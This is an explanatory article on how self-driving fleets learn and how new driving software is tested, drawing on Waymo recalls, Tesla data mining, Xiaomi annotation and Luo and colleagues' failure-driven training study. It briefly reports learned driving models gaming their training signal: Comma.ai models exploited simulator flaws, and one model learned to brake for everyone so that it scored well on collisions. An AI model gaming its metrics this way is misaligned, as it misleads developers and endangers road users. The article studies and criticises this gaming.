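# Offline and online learning in self-driving vehicles: how fleets learn, and how bad data and manipulation are kept out

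## Offline and online learning in a car that drives itself

In a self-driving vehicle, software steers, brakes and accelerates. Some of these systems are driver assistance, where a human watches the road throughout and stays responsible. Others are driverless, with no human supervising the driving. Both depend heavily on machine learning. Engineers gather recordings of driving, and a training program learns from them how the car should respond to what its sensors detect, so engineers don't have to write every rule by hand. This training can happen in a data centre before the software reaches the cars (offline learning) or in the car itself as it drives (online learning). The choice matters for safety because it determines whether anyone can check a change before it is used on public roads.

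Two minor collisions in Phoenix, Arizona, clearly illustrate offline learning. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the traffic lane beside it. A car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on with the pickup at the same angle, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup, also with its front left corner.

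Neither car had passengers and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) puts the interval between the collisions at "a few minutes", but it may have been shorter. Platform Aeronaut, a site that reproduces the crash reports companies send to the US road-safety regulator, gives 10:25 for the first collision (*Report 30270-7013*, 2024) and 10:27 for the second (*Report 30270-6878*, 2023).

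Both cars ran the same software, and the first collision did not change it in either of them. If the first car had met the pickup again that afternoon, it would have been just as likely to misjudge it, whereas a person who had just clipped a towed truck would be wary of the next one. Waymo's engineers did the learning by working out what had gone wrong, then writing and testing a fix. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that it began sending out the corrected software on 20 December 2023, nine days after the collisions, and had it on all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024, 32 days after the collisions. The recall came in February, after the repair was complete, and Hope (2024), in *Two Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Crashes Lead to Software Recall*, reported that it was the company's first.

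### From camera pictures to steering

Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, explains in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that Tesla uses a single neural network for all of the driving. The network takes in video from eight cameras, navigation instructions, sound, and the car's own speed and steering state. It outputs two numbers, the steering angle for the next time step and how hard to accelerate or brake. It has about 30 seconds of history to work from, which Elluswamy roughly estimates at two billion tokens (the small chunks in which a network takes its input). The network has to reduce these to the two correct numbers repeatedly, fast enough to keep up with traffic.

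Tampuu and Matiisen (2020) call this design end-to-end because it treats everything from the sensors to the steering command as one learning task. The more traditional modular design has a perception module that finds the objects around the car, a prediction module that estimates where they will be in the next few seconds, and a planning module that picks a path clear of them. Waymo attributed the Phoenix fault to its software's incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. The direction a vehicle points is normally a good clue to where it is going, but it was a very poor one here because the pickup was rolling backwards at an angle behind another truck.

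In either design, a neural network does a large amount of simple arithmetic. ALVINN, an early research system that learned to keep a vehicle on its path within a lane, is a small example. One version took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, which makes 960 inputs. These fed four intermediate nodes, which fed 30 output nodes, each standing for a different curvature of the path ahead. If every node connects to every node in the next layer, there are 960 × 4 + 4 × 30 = 3,960 connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one node affects the next. The weights hold everything the network has learned. Current driving networks work on the same principle but have far more weights.

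Training sets the weights. The training program feeds in a recorded image, looks at the steering that the network puts out, and compares it with what the human driver did at that moment. The gap between them is the error, E. For each weight *w*, the program calculates how E would change if *w* rose slightly, and then shifts *w* a little in the direction that makes E smaller:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂E/∂*w*

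Here η is a small number that keeps each step short. The program repeats this over many recordings until the error stops falling.

In use, the car computes steering from images with the same arithmetic as in training, but it does not compare the result with a correct answer or adjust its weights. Often it could not make that comparison, because a driverless car has no human driver whose steering could serve as the correct answer. To train itself on the road, it would need another source of correct answers.

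Offline learning, also known as batch learning, trains a model on a fixed set of data at one point in time, and what the model encounters in use does not update it. In online learning, new experience from operation keeps updating the model, so the system's behaviour changes over time. Neither term refers to an internet connection. A car that downloads new software every week is still an offline learner if a data centre did the training and the weights stay fixed between downloads.

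### Learning over a vehicle's life

How much learning is tolerable depends on which of five phases of its life a vehicle is in: research, development, operation, service, and change of user or end of life.

In research, engineers can try almost any offline or online method, including ones in which the system gathers its own training data by trial and error, because they work under controlled conditions or with a trained test driver ready to take over. They don't have to prove the system safe at this stage. The concern is whether results from a test track or a sample of recordings will carry over to the roads where the system will eventually drive.

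Offline learning takes place during development. Engineers gather as much relevant data as they can, train the model, test it and release it. The model is then frozen, and engineers describe it as a time-invariant system. If *x* stands for the sensor inputs, including the 30 seconds of history, and *w* for the weights, the output is *f*(*x*; *w*) with *w* constant, so the same stretch of inputs leads to the same steering in June as it did in March. Engineers can therefore test a frozen model in the ordinary way, because test results from March still apply to the system on the road in June.

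A frozen model is still hard to test. A person can find the faults in a short list of learned rules by reading it, but a large neural network can't be checked this way, and it has far too many possible inputs to try them all. To work around this, engineers can break the problem into smaller models that an expert can judge, or check the network against a conventional reference solution. They can also confine its inputs and outputs to the range that the training data covered, or limit how fast the outputs may change. Each of these measures gives up some of the advantages that made machine learning attractive.

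Online learning is most tempting during operation, when the car encounters its actual streets, its users and the ageing of its own machinery, none of which developers had data on beforehand. But once the weights change, the output becomes *f*(*x*; *w*ₜ), where *w*ₜ depends on the car's entire history up to time *t*, so any earlier test was of a different system. With driver assistance, a human may still catch the resulting mistakes, but in a driverless car a bad change directly affects how the car drives. One answer is to keep the adjustment within narrow limits. The other is to have the car check each change as it drives, which is itself a hard problem.

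A self-driving car should meet a stricter standard than a human driver when it learns, because engineers can freeze its software and try out a change before any car uses it. There is a fair objection to this, since human drivers learn on the road without anyone approving the changes. A novice passes one test and then picks up good and bad habits for the next fifty years, corrected by the police, the occasional crash and the anger of other drivers. But this correction comes only after the new behaviour is already in traffic, so it is tested on other road users. Society accepts that risk from people partly because there is no way to stop their driving habits from changing.

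In fleet learning, the manufacturer collects data from cars in service, trains and tests a new version of the driving software away from the road, and installs it later. If the update can be sent wirelessly, the car doesn't need to visit a workshop. Waymo's cars received the Phoenix correction this way. Experience on the road changes how the cars drive only after the new version has been tested, with a delay of days or weeks.

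The last phase, when a vehicle changes owners or is scrapped, raises the question of who keeps what it learned. If a car has adapted to the following distance or acceleration one person prefers, what it learned about them should move with them, especially where people hire rides instead of owning cars. This is technically simple because software can copy what it has learned.

### Four things that pass for learning

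Companies and journalists use "learning" for several processes that have little in common, some of which happen in the car within seconds.

One is short-term memory of the scene. Elluswamy gives the example of a stop sign, where the car must remember who arrived first to work out whose turn it is. This memory lasts about as long as the situation and doesn't change the model's weights. It can still fail badly. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at the line when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Something then briefly hid the officer from view, the car did not stay stopped, and a collision followed. In response, Waymo updated its software, and it finished sending out the update on 6 November, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic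 control*. The car can remember an officer by itself, but its software determines how it treats an officer it can no longer see.

When the map changes, one car can inform the others at once. Waymo (2020) described cars that detect when the road differs from the stored map, find another route, and share the change with the operations centre and the rest of the fleet "in real time". The cars receive a fact about a particular place, which doesn't make them any better at judging closed roads in general.

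In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, Waymo listed a software release of 29 May and a map update of 4 June as separate items. A flood case from 2026 shows that maps can be changed faster than driving software. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather restrictions to keep all 3,791 affected cars away from such roads when flooding was likely. It had no equally quick way to make the cars stop at deep water, and was still developing the final remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May.

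Cars have also long adjusted a few of their own parameters within limits set by the manufacturer. The usual example is adaptive transmission control, which changes how the gearbox shifts to suit the driving. This is online learning by the strict definition, but hardly anyone worries about it, because the parameters are few and their limits are fixed, so engineers can examine the permitted range before the car goes on sale.

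The remaining changes are to the driving model, either to its weights or to the code around them. Only these alter how a car responds to a kind of situation wherever it comes up, and would have helped with the towed pickup. A map entry would not have helped, because the hazard was moving down the road.

### One lesson, one mistake, every car

The advantage of a shared model, as Waymo writes of its updates, is that it is "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". If one car in Phoenix mishandles a backwards-facing pickup, that can lead to a correction in San Francisco cars that have never encountered one. Human drivers can't share what they learn in this way, so each new cohort of teenagers has to start from scratch.

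The drawback of shared software is that every car on a faulty version has the fault, whereas a bad batch of brake parts may affect only a minority of a carmaker's cars. On the recall form for the towed-truck fault, Waymo entered 100 per cent as the estimated share of vehicles with the defect.

Shared software can have fewer crashes than people do overall and still fail in clusters. Suppose, for illustration, that one human driver in a hundred would misjudge the angled pickup. The chance that two drivers in a row both hit it is then 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a fleet's software handles 99 out of 100 odd situations perfectly and always fails in the remaining one. Its average failure rate is also 1 in 100, but if the pickup is the situation it fails in, every car that encounters it will hit it.

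Waymo's cars made similar errors in clusters in 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company described five events on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo traced the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software version.

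The correction reached the whole fleet but did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide. It also issued a new recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet, without a permanent fix ready. Most of the school bus violations that NHTSA is now examining also happened after Waymo said its fix was on every affected car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

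Letting each car learn for itself would break up these clusters, since a bad habit picked up by one car would not spread to the others. But Waymo would then have to test 4,488 different driving models, all of them still changing.

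## From driving logs and crash records to a retrained model

Engineers call the process behind fleet learning a data flywheel or a data engine. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a cycle in which developers look for cases where the model in use made a wrong prediction or its training data had a wrong label, have those cases relabelled, retrain the model on the corrected data, and release it again.

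Developers have to find the few useful seconds in an enormous amount of uneventful driving and then decide what the car should have done in them, and both tasks are much harder than they sound.

### Finding the useful seconds

A network learns nothing new from most driving. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) said that a random sample from Tesla's fleet would be mostly boring highway driving, and that the fleet produces more data than Tesla could ever store. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, reported that the fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving data every day, or about 4.4 million hours. The cars can't upload all of it, so software has to select what is worth sending.

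Tesla explained an early form of this in 2021, when it was moving to a camera-only system. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) covers a talk in which Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's self-driving work, argued for that change. Engineers put a new network into customers' cars in "shadow mode". NVIDIA, which made the chips in Tesla's training computer, says the network makes predictions while the car is driving but does not control it. Engineers also wrote triggers, which are conditions that make a car save a short clip and send it in. The AI newsletter Dynamically Typed counted 221 triggers and suggested adding one for unlit traffic lights on the back of a moving truck.

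The engineers looked at what the shadow network got wrong, adjusted the triggers to catch more similar scenes, turned the errors into tests, added the new clips to the training data and retrained. They went through this cycle seven times before the release, by which point they had a million 10-second clips containing six billion labelled objects. The clips total about 2,800 hours, an amount of driving that Tesla's fleet now does in about a minute at the rate Teslarati reports.

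Tesla still used triggers in 2025. Elluswamy said it also used small neural networks that each look for one kind of scene, and constantly compared the driving model's predictions with what happened. If a person brakes hard where the model predicted the car would keep going, the clip is probably worth keeping. But the disagreement doesn't show which was right, since the person may have braked for no good reason. In June 2026, Elluswamy said this mining of fleet data had taught the software to slow down for a car that was only starting to spin out, but he didn't explain in detail how Tesla now does it.

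A driverless car has no human driver to compare with, so Waymo uses another model, which it calls the Critic. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes how the Critic automatically flags poor driving in the driving logs. The problems it looks for range from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). It covers the millions of miles that the cars drive each week and tens of billions more in simulation. Riders and local people report further problems, and engineers concentrate on the most complicated cases.

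Waymo used to train mainly on driving by people. Its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage, so most of its raw material is the software's own driving, both good and bad, which makes the Critic's judgement very important. Waymo writes that without a good Critic the driving model risks "grading its own homework", but it builds both the Critic and the driving model from the same underlying model, the Waymo Foundation Model. If that model misreads a pickup being towed backwards, the Critic could misread it too and approve the driving. The Critic does have the advantage of hindsight, and Waymo will learn of a collision even if the Critic misses the mistake, so the main concern is mistakes that don't cause a collision.

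Some carmakers also collect measurements that a camera can't provide. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Rivian uses lidar data from its customers' cars. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, whereas a network with only camera images must estimate them.

### Deciding what the car should have done

Before a network can learn from a clip, developers have to add the correct answers, including labels for what is in the picture. In 2021, Tesla did this with a combination of human annotators, radar readings and very large neural networks that would have been too slow to run in a car. Waymo also uses automatic labelling. A labelling program in a data centre doesn't have to work in real time, and it can use the rest of the recording. The Waymo cars in Phoenix had to predict which way the towed pickup would move, but a program processing the recording afterwards can determine where the pickup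 went and add that answer to the earlier frames.

People still do a lot of this work. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* describes hundreds of workers in a Utah office reviewing clips from cars using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They mark good and bad driving and report problems to engineers. In some clips the car hits a cat, dog or deer, sometimes without braking first. Occasionally a clip shows a near miss with children playing in the street.

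The network has to learn what the car should have done as well as what was in the picture. It can copy a competent human driver, but copying a recording of the software making a mistake would teach it the same mistake again. Waymo therefore generates a better alternative for each event that the Critic flags and trains on that alternative. It then runs the retrained model in simulation, where the Critic checks that the problem is gone. Waymo doesn't explain how it generates the alternatives.

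Xiaomi's car division gives more detail in *DriveFoundry* (November 2026). For each scene, Xiaomi stores several manoeuvres the car could have made, including the one it did make. Each is rated for safety, comfort, efficiency, compliance with the rules and following the route. Software drafts the annotations and people correct them. Nobody can observe the outcome of a manoeuvre the car didn't make, so those ratings come from rules, simulation or human review, and Xiaomi records which.

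With several options on file, Xiaomi can split a bad decision into two errors:

loss = (best possible action − best option considered) + (best option considered − option chosen)

Suppose the best action, slowing down and waiting behind an obstacle, would have scored 10. The model generated two options, one worth 9 and one worth 4, and chose the one worth 4. It lost 1 point because it did not generate the best action, and another 5 because it chose the worse of its two options. More examples of good manoeuvres would hardly help this model, which needs to get better at telling good options from bad ones.

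Annotators also compare versions of a scene that differ in one factor, to establish whether that factor changes which actions are allowed or which action is best. These comparisons matter because a network can easily learn to brake for the wrong reason, such as shaking tree branches, in Elluswamy's example.

In simulation, Xiaomi's model had fewer close encounters and left the road less often than Alpamayo 2 Super, a model nearly four times its size, but it made less progress and had a lower overall score. The comparison was between complete systems, so it can't show how much the annotation method contributed.

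### Retraining the model and making it fit in a car

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how developers commonly train a driving model in two phases. The model first learns to imitate people, which produces natural, predictable driving in ordinary traffic but works poorly in rare situations, where there are few examples to copy and people respond inconsistently. The developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out actions, usually in simulation, and receives rewards or penalties for the results. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. Nebot and Berrio Perez think this could eventually make the software safer than the people it first imitated, if developers choose the rewards well and the simulation is accurate.

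Waymo calls this practice in simulation its inner learning loop. Its outer loop starts with real-world driving that the Critic flags and ends with a new version of the driving software, which goes to the cars after it passes a safety review. The outer loop reveals problems that nobody thought to simulate, which Waymo can then fix with enough practice in the inner loop.

For this to work, the simulated traffic has to react to what the model does. Waymo compares replaying a recording to stepping into a video in which the other cars move but don't react to you. If the model brakes earlier than the original car did, the driver behind should brake too. In a replay, that driver continues as recorded and may pass through the model's car.

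Retraining a model only on corrections can also make it worse at situations it already handles well, because its weights shift to fit the corrections. Xiaomi therefore mixes each batch of corrections with a sample of earlier data.

The resulting model may still be too big for a car. Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, which would be too slow to make decisions in traffic, and then uses distillation to train smaller "student" models, which learn to reproduce the teacher's output instead of a human driver's steering. Waymo also distills its simulator and its Critic, because running the large versions over hundreds of millions of miles would take too much computing. A student may fail to match its teacher in some rare situation, so Waymo has to test the student itself. In the car, a separate validation layer also checks the student's planned paths.

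Comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device that people add to their own cars, skips much of the sorting and labelling. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the company first trains a world model on 2.5 million minutes of unlabelled video from its users. This network predicts what the cameras would see next if the car steered or accelerated in a given way. A much smaller driving model is then trained inside the world model, which generates both the video and the actions that the driving model should learn. During training, the world model also receives data on where the recorded drive went next, which helps it generate good actions.

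Comma.ai switched to this method partly because its earlier driving models learned to exploit flaws in its hand-coded simulator, so they improved in the simulator but not on the road. The company expects this to stop as long as the driving model is smaller than the world model it trains in. That is plausible, because a small model has less capacity to learn the quirks of a large one, but it is not guaranteed.

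Tesla also trains a world model, a simulator of driving, on the same recordings as its driving model. Even bad driving is useful for this, because the simulator has to show what happens after a bad decision.

### What a crash contributes

When a car crashes, its recording goes to the company that made the software. These recordings are some of the best training material, but outsiders may never see them. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that killed a teacher while turning left. Tesla holds the video. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another Tesla that crossed a median and killed a man. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, but details were redacted. Tesla's engineers can retrain on recordings like these, but other developers can't, and nobody outside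 the company can check whether the software learned the right behavior from them.

US companies must also report certain crashes to NHTSA, including those in which the system was switched off up to 30 seconds before impact. Tesla's own safety statistics go back only five seconds, as Jacobs points out in *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable*. If the software steers towards a barrier, the driver takes over, and the car hits the barrier ten seconds later, the crash counts under the federal rule but not in Tesla's statistics. A developer that used the five-second window to select training clips would also miss this crash, although there is no evidence that Tesla does this.

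A crash report describes what happened in words and form entries, so someone has to rebuild the scene before a network can learn from it. Adver-City, a dataset that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, contains dangerous road layouts recreated in a driving simulator from real accident reports, with glare and heavy fog added. Rebuilding a scene from a written report involves a lot of guesswork about exact positions and speeds.

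Engineers have much less to guess when they start from a recording. Elluswamy showed a clip in which an earlier version of Tesla's software passed too close to someone walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Tesla regenerated the scene with newer software in control, and the car gave the pedestrian more room. Engineers can also change the scene, and in another example they made a neighbouring car cut in on an ordinary highway recording.

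In this way, a single crash can produce hundreds of training scenes. For the Phoenix pickup, combining ten towing angles, five speeds and four kinds of lighting would make 200 scenes. These would be less useful than data from 200 separate crashes, because if the reconstruction misrepresents how a towed vehicle swings through a bend, all 200 scenes repeat the error.

### Near misses and time to collision

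Crashes are too rare to learn from on their own. Waymo's fleet hit the pickup twice, and a network trained on those two recordings could simply memorise them. A crash record also shows only whether a collision happened, so it doesn't distinguish a car that passed with plenty of room from one that avoided a collision by half a second. Near misses are far more common, and engineers can grade them by how close the car came to crashing.

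The usual measure is time to collision (TTC), the time left before two road users would hit each other if both kept the same speed and direction. For something directly in the car's path, TTC is the distance to it divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

Say a car is travelling at 4 metres per second, about 9 mph, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 6 metres ahead. The TTC is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 seconds. If the car takes half a second to react, it covers 2 metres before it starts to brake. To stop 1 metre short of the pedestrian, it has 3 metres left. The braking it needs is the speed squared divided by twice the distance, 16 ÷ 6, or about 2.7 metres per second squared, which is firm but unremarkable. With a TTC of 1.1 seconds, only 1.4 metres would remain and the car would need 5.7, more like an emergency stop. For this speed, reaction time and margin, the general formula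 is:

braking needed = 8 ÷ (4 × TTC − 3)

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to grade how difficult an encounter is. The difficulty rises steeply as the time to collision (TTC) falls, and a tenth of a second changes it far more at 1.1 seconds than at 2.

TTC can be misleading. A car braking gently towards a queue may have a TTC of 2.5 seconds without anything being wrong. A car that passes very close to a pedestrian without ever being on course to hit them has no TTC at all, and this may well have been true of the Tesla that passed the dog walker. Developers therefore need to measure clearance too, as Xiaomi does. Calculating TTC also depends on knowing where the other road user is going. In Phoenix, the software had mispredicted the pickup's motion, so a TTC based on that prediction could have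 looked safe until very late. Developers can calculate TTC more reliably afterwards, using the paths that the vehicles and pedestrians actually took.

### Training a model on its own failures

Luo and colleagues wanted to teach existing driving models to cope with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The public collection of recorded drives they used, nuScenes, contained no such events. So they rebuilt 140 of its street scenes in 3D, added a vehicle parked at the kerb, and had a pedestrian walk out from behind it with a time to collision of 1.1 to 2 seconds.

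Each scene had a second version with the parked vehicle but no pedestrian. A simple rule-based program, which the researchers call the expert, provided the correct driving for both versions. It slowed to 4 metres per second before reaching the parked vehicle, braked if a pedestrian appeared, and otherwise drove on.

After each round of training, the researchers tested the model on 200 fixed events, divided into four TTC ranges, and worked out how often it failed in each. The next round's new events went to the ranges in proportion to their failure rates:

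share for a range = its failure rate ÷ sum of all four failure rates

For example, if the model failed in 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of events in the four ranges, those ranges would receive 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the new events. A minimum weight ensured that each range still received some new events after the model stopped failing in it. The researchers set aside separate scenes for the final test.

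For ReCogDrive, one of the three models in the study, this targeting raised the share of plans without a collision to 0.751. The same amount of training with events spread evenly across the ranges reached 0.691, so targeting helped modestly. Ordinary driving data made up 80 per cent of the training mix. The model's error on normal driving rose by 5.4 per cent with that data included and by 41.3 per cent without it.

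The twin scenes without a pedestrian were just as important. When ReCogDrive was trained without them, its share of collision-free plans jumped to 0.944, but it had learned to brake whether or not anyone was there. In the empty scenes, its plans covered only 22 per cent of the expert's distance, down from 67 per cent. A developer who counted only collisions would have picked the worse model. Another model in the study, LAW, barely moved in simulation before its extra training, so it hit nobody.

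AutoVLA is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and written instructions and outputs a path for the car. The researchers first gave it five rounds of open-loop training, in which it learned from recordings of the expert's driving. Its share of collision-free plans rose from 0.261 to 0.579. But when it controlled the simulated car, its collisions with the pedestrian rose from 58 of 163 events (a rate of 0.356) before the training to 122 (0.749) afterwards.

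The model planned better but drove much worse because open-loop training and testing both kept it on the expert's path. In training, every image came from somewhere along the expert's drive. In the test, the researchers put the model in the expert's position, asked for a plan, and then moved it to the expert's next position whatever it had planned, so a mistake had no consequences. In closed-loop simulation, the model's decision determines where the car is half a second later. If the model slows a little too late, its next image comes from a position and speed the expert never reached. It has no training for that situation, so its next decision is likely to be worse, and the errors build up.

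The pedestrian example shows how quickly this becomes serious. At 4 metres per second and 6 metres away, the expert needs to brake at 2.7 metres per second squared. A car in the same place at 6 metres per second travels 3 metres while reacting. With the 1-metre margin, it has 2 metres to stop in and needs to brake at 9 metres per second squared, above the limit of 8 that the researchers set for the expert. AutoVLA had mostly learned to slow down early, which it did in 57.5 per cent of cases after the open-loop rounds, up from 10 per cent. It braked harder once the pedestrian appeared in only 11.5 per cent, up from 9, so it had few other ways to avoid a collision if it arrived too fast. This fits the results well, but the study doesn't prove that it caused the extra collisions.

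In closed-loop training, the researchers let AutoVLA drive in simulation and collected the situations it reached. The expert then worked out what to do in each one, and the model trained on those answers, which gave it examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. After two rounds, it hit the pedestrian in 20 of the 163 events (12.3 per cent) and got past safely in 78.5 per cent, compared with 59.5 per cent before any of the extra training.

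Open-loop training doesn't always backfire like this. ReCogDrive's collision rate in closed-loop simulation fell from 0.436 to 0.098 after the open-loop rounds, and then to 0.049 with closed-loop training. But a developer can't tell from open-loop scores whether a model will do better or worse in closed-loop simulation, since both models' open-loop scores improved.

### Can a car learn from a world that AI made up?

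Closed-loop training needs a simulated world, and AI models increasingly generate it. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Axios in *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (February 2026) that simulation is essential. But he questioned where the ground truth is when "you have AI talking to AI". He also said that even the best simulators can't anticipate every hazard, and that relying on synthetic data brings risks that people don't fully understand.

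Suppose a world model generates wet roads on which cars stop as quickly as they do on dry ones. A driving model trained on this data will learn to brake too late in the rain. If the developers then test it in the same simulation, it will pass, and the error will first show up on a real wet road. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, objects to using simulated data for both building and checking a model, and expects the practice to cause deaths.

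Waymo replied with its safety record. It says that in 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had a tenth as many crashes involving serious injury or worse as human drivers would have had. This figure comes from the company's own peer-reviewed research, and it is good evidence that Waymo's whole process produces a safe driver in the conditions where its cars have driven. It is much weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate. Waymo says its world model can generate tornadoes and wandering elephants, but driving in American cities can't show whether it simulates them accurately.

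Raquel Urtasun, the founder of the self-driving developer Waabi, said its simulator had a realism score of 99.7 per cent, based on tests that compare how the vehicle drives in the real world and in simulation. The real drives provide some ground truth, but only for situations that Waabi has real examples of, and the main reason for simulating is to practise other situations. Urtasun also thinks developers should have to prove that their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on simulated driving tests.

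Luo and colleagues checked their simulated results with a real van in an empty parking lot, using a rope to pull a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked vehicle. The original ReCogDrive got past safely in one run out of five. The version with open-loop training succeeded in four, and the version with additional closed-loop training, which had been the best in simulation, succeeded in two. The researchers suspect that the simulator was part of the cause. It carried out only the first half-second of each plan before switching to a new one, so the training improved that part and neglected the rest. The van took about 0.8 seconds to compute a plan, which may have made this worse, since the first half-second could be out of date by the time the plan was ready.

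With only five runs per version, even the difference between one success and four would turn up by chance about one time in five if the two versions were equally good. Still, the fifteen runs with the van and a dummy on a rope revealed a possible weakness that the simulated driving scores had not shown.

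## Testing a new version and releasing it to the fleet

Retraining produces a candidate version, which may not drive better than the one already in the cars. The developer runs the cheapest tests first, so that most bad candidates fail before they are tested on public roads.

One quick check is to run the candidate through a growing collection of situations that earlier versions got wrong. Engineers use it to catch regressions, which are faults in something the previous version did correctly. A pass means little if the model trained on the same recording used in the test, since it may have memorised the answer. With the towed pickup in Phoenix, for example, engineers could train on some towing angles and test on others.

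Open-loop tests need no simulated traffic, so a data centre can quickly test a candidate on thousands of hours of recorded driving. Shadow mode is also open-loop, even though it runs on real roads, because the surrounding traffic reacts to whoever is driving and not to the candidate.

Candidates then go to closed-loop simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo's engineers identify the scenarios that matter for the places and conditions where the cars will drive. The candidate drives each scenario, and the engineers score it for collisions and serious injuries, add up the results and compare them with criteria set in advance. They also record which scenarios come from earlier releases and which are new, because a candidate could otherwise score better by facing an easier test.

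A candidate that passes can go into a few cars, with trained test drivers ready to take over. If that goes well, the developer releases it to part of the fleet and then to the rest. Testing continues after release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company monitors whether its cars still meet the standards it used to approve them. If they don't, the developer can restore the previous version, restrict where the cars drive, or quickly release a fix.

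Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for deployment, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy*. It applies them to safety-relevant software updates as well as to new cities and new vehicle models, and a steering committee and a Safety Board oversee the decision. Waymo argues that no single measure is sufficient. That is reasonable, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of a company that wants to release the software.

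### Why a low prediction error is not enough

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues tested how well open-loop scores predict how well a model drives. (They call open-loop tests "offline" and closed-loop tests "online", a separate distinction from offline and online learning.) They trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car while a rule-based program controlled its speed. They measured each network's average squared steering error on recorded drives, then had it attempt 25 trips in a town it had never seen.

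The correlation between low error and good driving was 0.39, whereas it would be close to 1 if low error reliably meant good driving. Differences in error accounted for only about 15 per cent of the differences in how many trips the networks completed. The researchers left out the worse half of the networks, which tends to lower a correlation. But a developer choosing a release is in a similar position, because the worst candidates have already been ruled out.

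Two of the networks had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 56 per cent of its trips and the other 4 per cent. In another pair with similar errors, one network drove well and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

An average error can hide a few large mistakes. For example, over 1,000 frames of video, one network's steering might always be off by 1 degree, alternating between left and right. The car would wobble slightly, and the average squared error would be 1. A second network might steer perfectly in 990 frames but be off by 10 degrees in the 10 frames where the car should start a turn. That car would miss the turn, but its average squared error would also be 1, because 10 × 10² ÷ 1,000 = 1.

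Codevilla and colleagues got better predictions when they changed the test. Adding recordings from two side-facing cameras raised the correlation to 0.77, probably because these recordings showed the road as it looks to a car that has strayed from the expert's path. The researchers also ignored small errors by sorting the steering into left, straight and right and counting the wrong answers. This gave a correlation of 0.65, even with only the front camera.

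The researchers also imitated a developer's choice by trying to pick the best network from each of 12 groups. Choosing the network with the lowest squared error found the best driver in 6 groups, while choosing the one whose error least often exceeded a tenth of the correct steering angle found it in 10.

These networks only steered, and only in simple towns. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison with 82 variants of more capable models on 36 longer routes. They scored each drive by how much of the route the car completed, with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The left-straight-right measure had a correlation of only 0.22 with these scores. The correlation was 0.56 for the measure that had picked the best driver in 10 of 12 groups.

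Aich and colleagues proposed a measure that gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by running the same input through a model several times with random parts of the network switched off, and measuring how much the outputs varied. Weighting errors this way raised the correlation to 0.69, and using several separate models instead of one raised it to 0.80. They tuned the measure's settings, so a developer should check it on models not used in the tuning. Their only real-world tests used small vehicles, including a converted remote-controlled car. On that car's longer outdoor routes, a plain average error predicted the driving score better than the new measure did.

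Open-loop tests are a sensible way to throw out bad candidates, but neither study found one good enough to approve a release.

### Deciding whether the new version is better

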